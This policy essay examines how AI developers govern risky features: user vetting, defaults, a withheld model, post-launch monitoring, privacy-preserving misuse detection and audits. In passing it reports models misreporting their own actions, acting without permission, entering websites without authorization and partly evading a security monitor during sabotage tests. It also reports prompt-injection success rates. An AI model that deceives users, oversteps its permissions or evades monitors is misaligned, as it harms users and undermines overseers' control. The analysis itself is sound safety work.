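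Developers can also restrict a feature to verified customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out. OpenAI also limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research, to organizations with "strong internal controls". Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, warns in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that legitimate researchers are harder to define outside American institutions. A vetting rule can exclude honest people just because the developer doesn't know their university.

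The developer can also switch off the riskiest functions. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. The version it released in September refused to write working demonstrations of security flaws. The Next Web (2026) reported that businesses had no access until an administrator turned it on. By contrast, OpenAI turned dots on by default for Enterprise customers in December. The default matters because many administrators will never change it.

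Using a weaker model can also make a feature safer, if the model is weaker at the tasks that create the risk. A less capable model is less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, but it may be easier to fool with a malicious email. For an assistant, the best choice may be the model that stays within its permissions most reliably, even if a newer one finishes more tasks.

Finally, an approval can expire. If approval for a trial lapses after 90 days, the team has to come back with results to keep the feature running, so the trial doesn't become permanent by default. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, it said it might revisit the decision but set no date.

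These options all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025 for more safety tests, Sam Altman wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Zeff (2026) reported the reasons in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

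OpenAI told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of future models. Zeff's account fits the company's release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

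The two faults are especially bad together in an assistant. If Juniper places an order without asking and then tells Rosa it hasn't ordered anything, she gets no chance to refuse the order and doesn't know to cancel it.

The next day OpenAI launched dots, which run on the older GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the older model was reasonable if the newer one was worse at telling the truth and staying within its permissions. GPT-6 Astra had done well on one related test of honesty. When its search tool was broken, it failed to tell the user in 1.6% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was less reliable about permissions, as the tests with several tasks in a row had shown.

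Altman didn't mention the concerns about the withheld model in his keynote, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). When asked about safety afterwards, he said OpenAI was investing more in the security and monitoring of agents.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes refuse to release a finished model, even while a rival's assistant is drawing users. How firm the rule is remains unclear, partly because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the two scores or the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The refusal is also weaker evidence of a firm rule because it came at a time that favoured caution. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization, and the White House was about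 to host AI executives.

### Watching a feature after launch

Before launch, the developer should decide what to count and at what number it will switch the feature off. For an assistant, useful counts include payments that users dispute, messages they try to recall and memories they delete as false. For a fine-tuning service, the provider can repeat its refusal tests on a sample of live models. The developer should also practise withdrawing the feature. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, but switching off an assistant won't cancel any orders in progress, close any open logins or correct any false notes in its memory.

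OpenAI runs a separate monitoring system on Astra's work whenever the model uses tools, and has extended it to dots. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the monitoring uses 20% more computing power. That is a lot to add to every task, but if an assistant can spend money, its mistakes may cost more than the monitoring.

The monitor gives only partial protection. When OpenAI tested whether the model could evade it during sabotage tasks, dots had "some success" at avoiding the top-priority alert that pages the security team. A monitor built for that test, with access to the full record of the model's work, caught nearly everything. Monitoring may also get harder because newer models can control their visible reasoning better and could leave out signs of trouble. When told to write their reasoning in an unusual way, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length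 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

An outside review in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Misuse that one conversation doesn't reveal

Some misuse becomes visible only when a monitor can compare many interactions. Suppose one user in a million is working on a biological weapon. Each of that user's conversations looks only slightly suspicious, so that such a user is 1.5 times as likely to have it as an ordinary user. After one conversation, the odds are 1.5 in a million. After 20 independent conversations of this kind, they are

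1.5²⁰ / 1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 300

A monitor that keeps no record of earlier conversations never gets beyond the first figure. The whole history gives good reason to look more closely, but about 299 of every 300 such users would still be innocent. Somebody would need to read the conversations to tell the innocent users from the others.

That conflicts with a promise OpenAI makes to some businesses. Under Zero Data Retention, it doesn't keep an eligible API customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review and legally required reports. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this promise, since some would otherwise break their own promises to patients and clients.

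OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, an attempt to monitor for misuse while keeping customers' content private. The customer keeps the content on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated programs look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the activity, not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

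OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start a wider rollout in September. The company noted that some recent model releases had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, read this as an indirect criticism of Anthropic.

The design is an improvement on checking each request alone, but it moves the difficult judgement to the customer. A company that gets a false alarm has to reveal confidential text or risk losing access. A dishonest company won't share anything, so OpenAI has to act on a category and a severity score that it can't check. A customer who stores the history might also delete or change part of it, and the August announcement doesn't explain how the system would detect that. If a group splits a project between several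 customers' accounts, the relevant conversations may be stored separately.

A developer could reduce the conflict by giving customers more privacy when the risk is lower. It could keep no data from a business that uses a small tuned model to sort invoices. A business that wants advanced help with biology could accept checks across conversations and agree in advance on an independent person who may read the content after a serious alert.

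### What companies publish about the two features

OpenAI has published far more about its assistants than about its fine-tuning service. The table covers the launch posts and guides for fine-tuning, and two safety documents for assistants.

| Document | Tests named | Scores given | Outside testers | Failures admitted | Approval recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning | 13 safety categories | None | None named | None | None |
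| Microsoft's launch post and guides for GPT-4 fine-tuning | Four categories, simulated conversations | None | None named | None | None |
| Anthropic's launch post for Claude 3 Haiku fine-tuning | None for safety | None for safety | None named | None | None |
| Anthropic's post on Claude for Chrome, 2025 | 123 prompt-injection cases | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after | None named | Deleted messages, remaining attacks | None |
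| OpenAI's appendix on dots, 2026 | New, repeated and inherited tests | For most tests | External red-teamers for dots, and several organizations for the model | Known vulnerabilities, scope violations, some evasion of alerts | Advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision |

Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research were among the outside organizations that tested GPT-6 Astra. Readers can compare their results with OpenAI's own, but these tests don't replace outside tests of dots.

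The difference is partly because a guide teaches customers how to use a service, while a system card reports safety tests. Still, the fine-tuning documents don't give the checks' failure rates. OpenAI's researchers have published careful studies of what fine-tuning can do to a model, so the company could probably report how many deliberately harmful jobs its service stopped without revealing how to evade the checks.

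### The outside audits

On the day dots launched, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" check whether the controls work, and have a board committee at each company evaluate the auditors' reports, according to AsiaOne.

An audit of controls is different from a safety test. The auditor might never prompt the model, and a company could follow its procedures perfectly while using a weak test. Companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

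Even so, an auditor is well placed to catch the failure that Toner described. The auditor could pick 50 features at random from a list of every feature the company turned on during the year, and ask for the written approval of each. If the company had released 10% of its features without written approval, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about once in 200 audits (0.9⁵⁰). The auditor doesn't need to know machine learning to do this, but has to get the list from the launch software, not from the people who were supposed to ask for approval.
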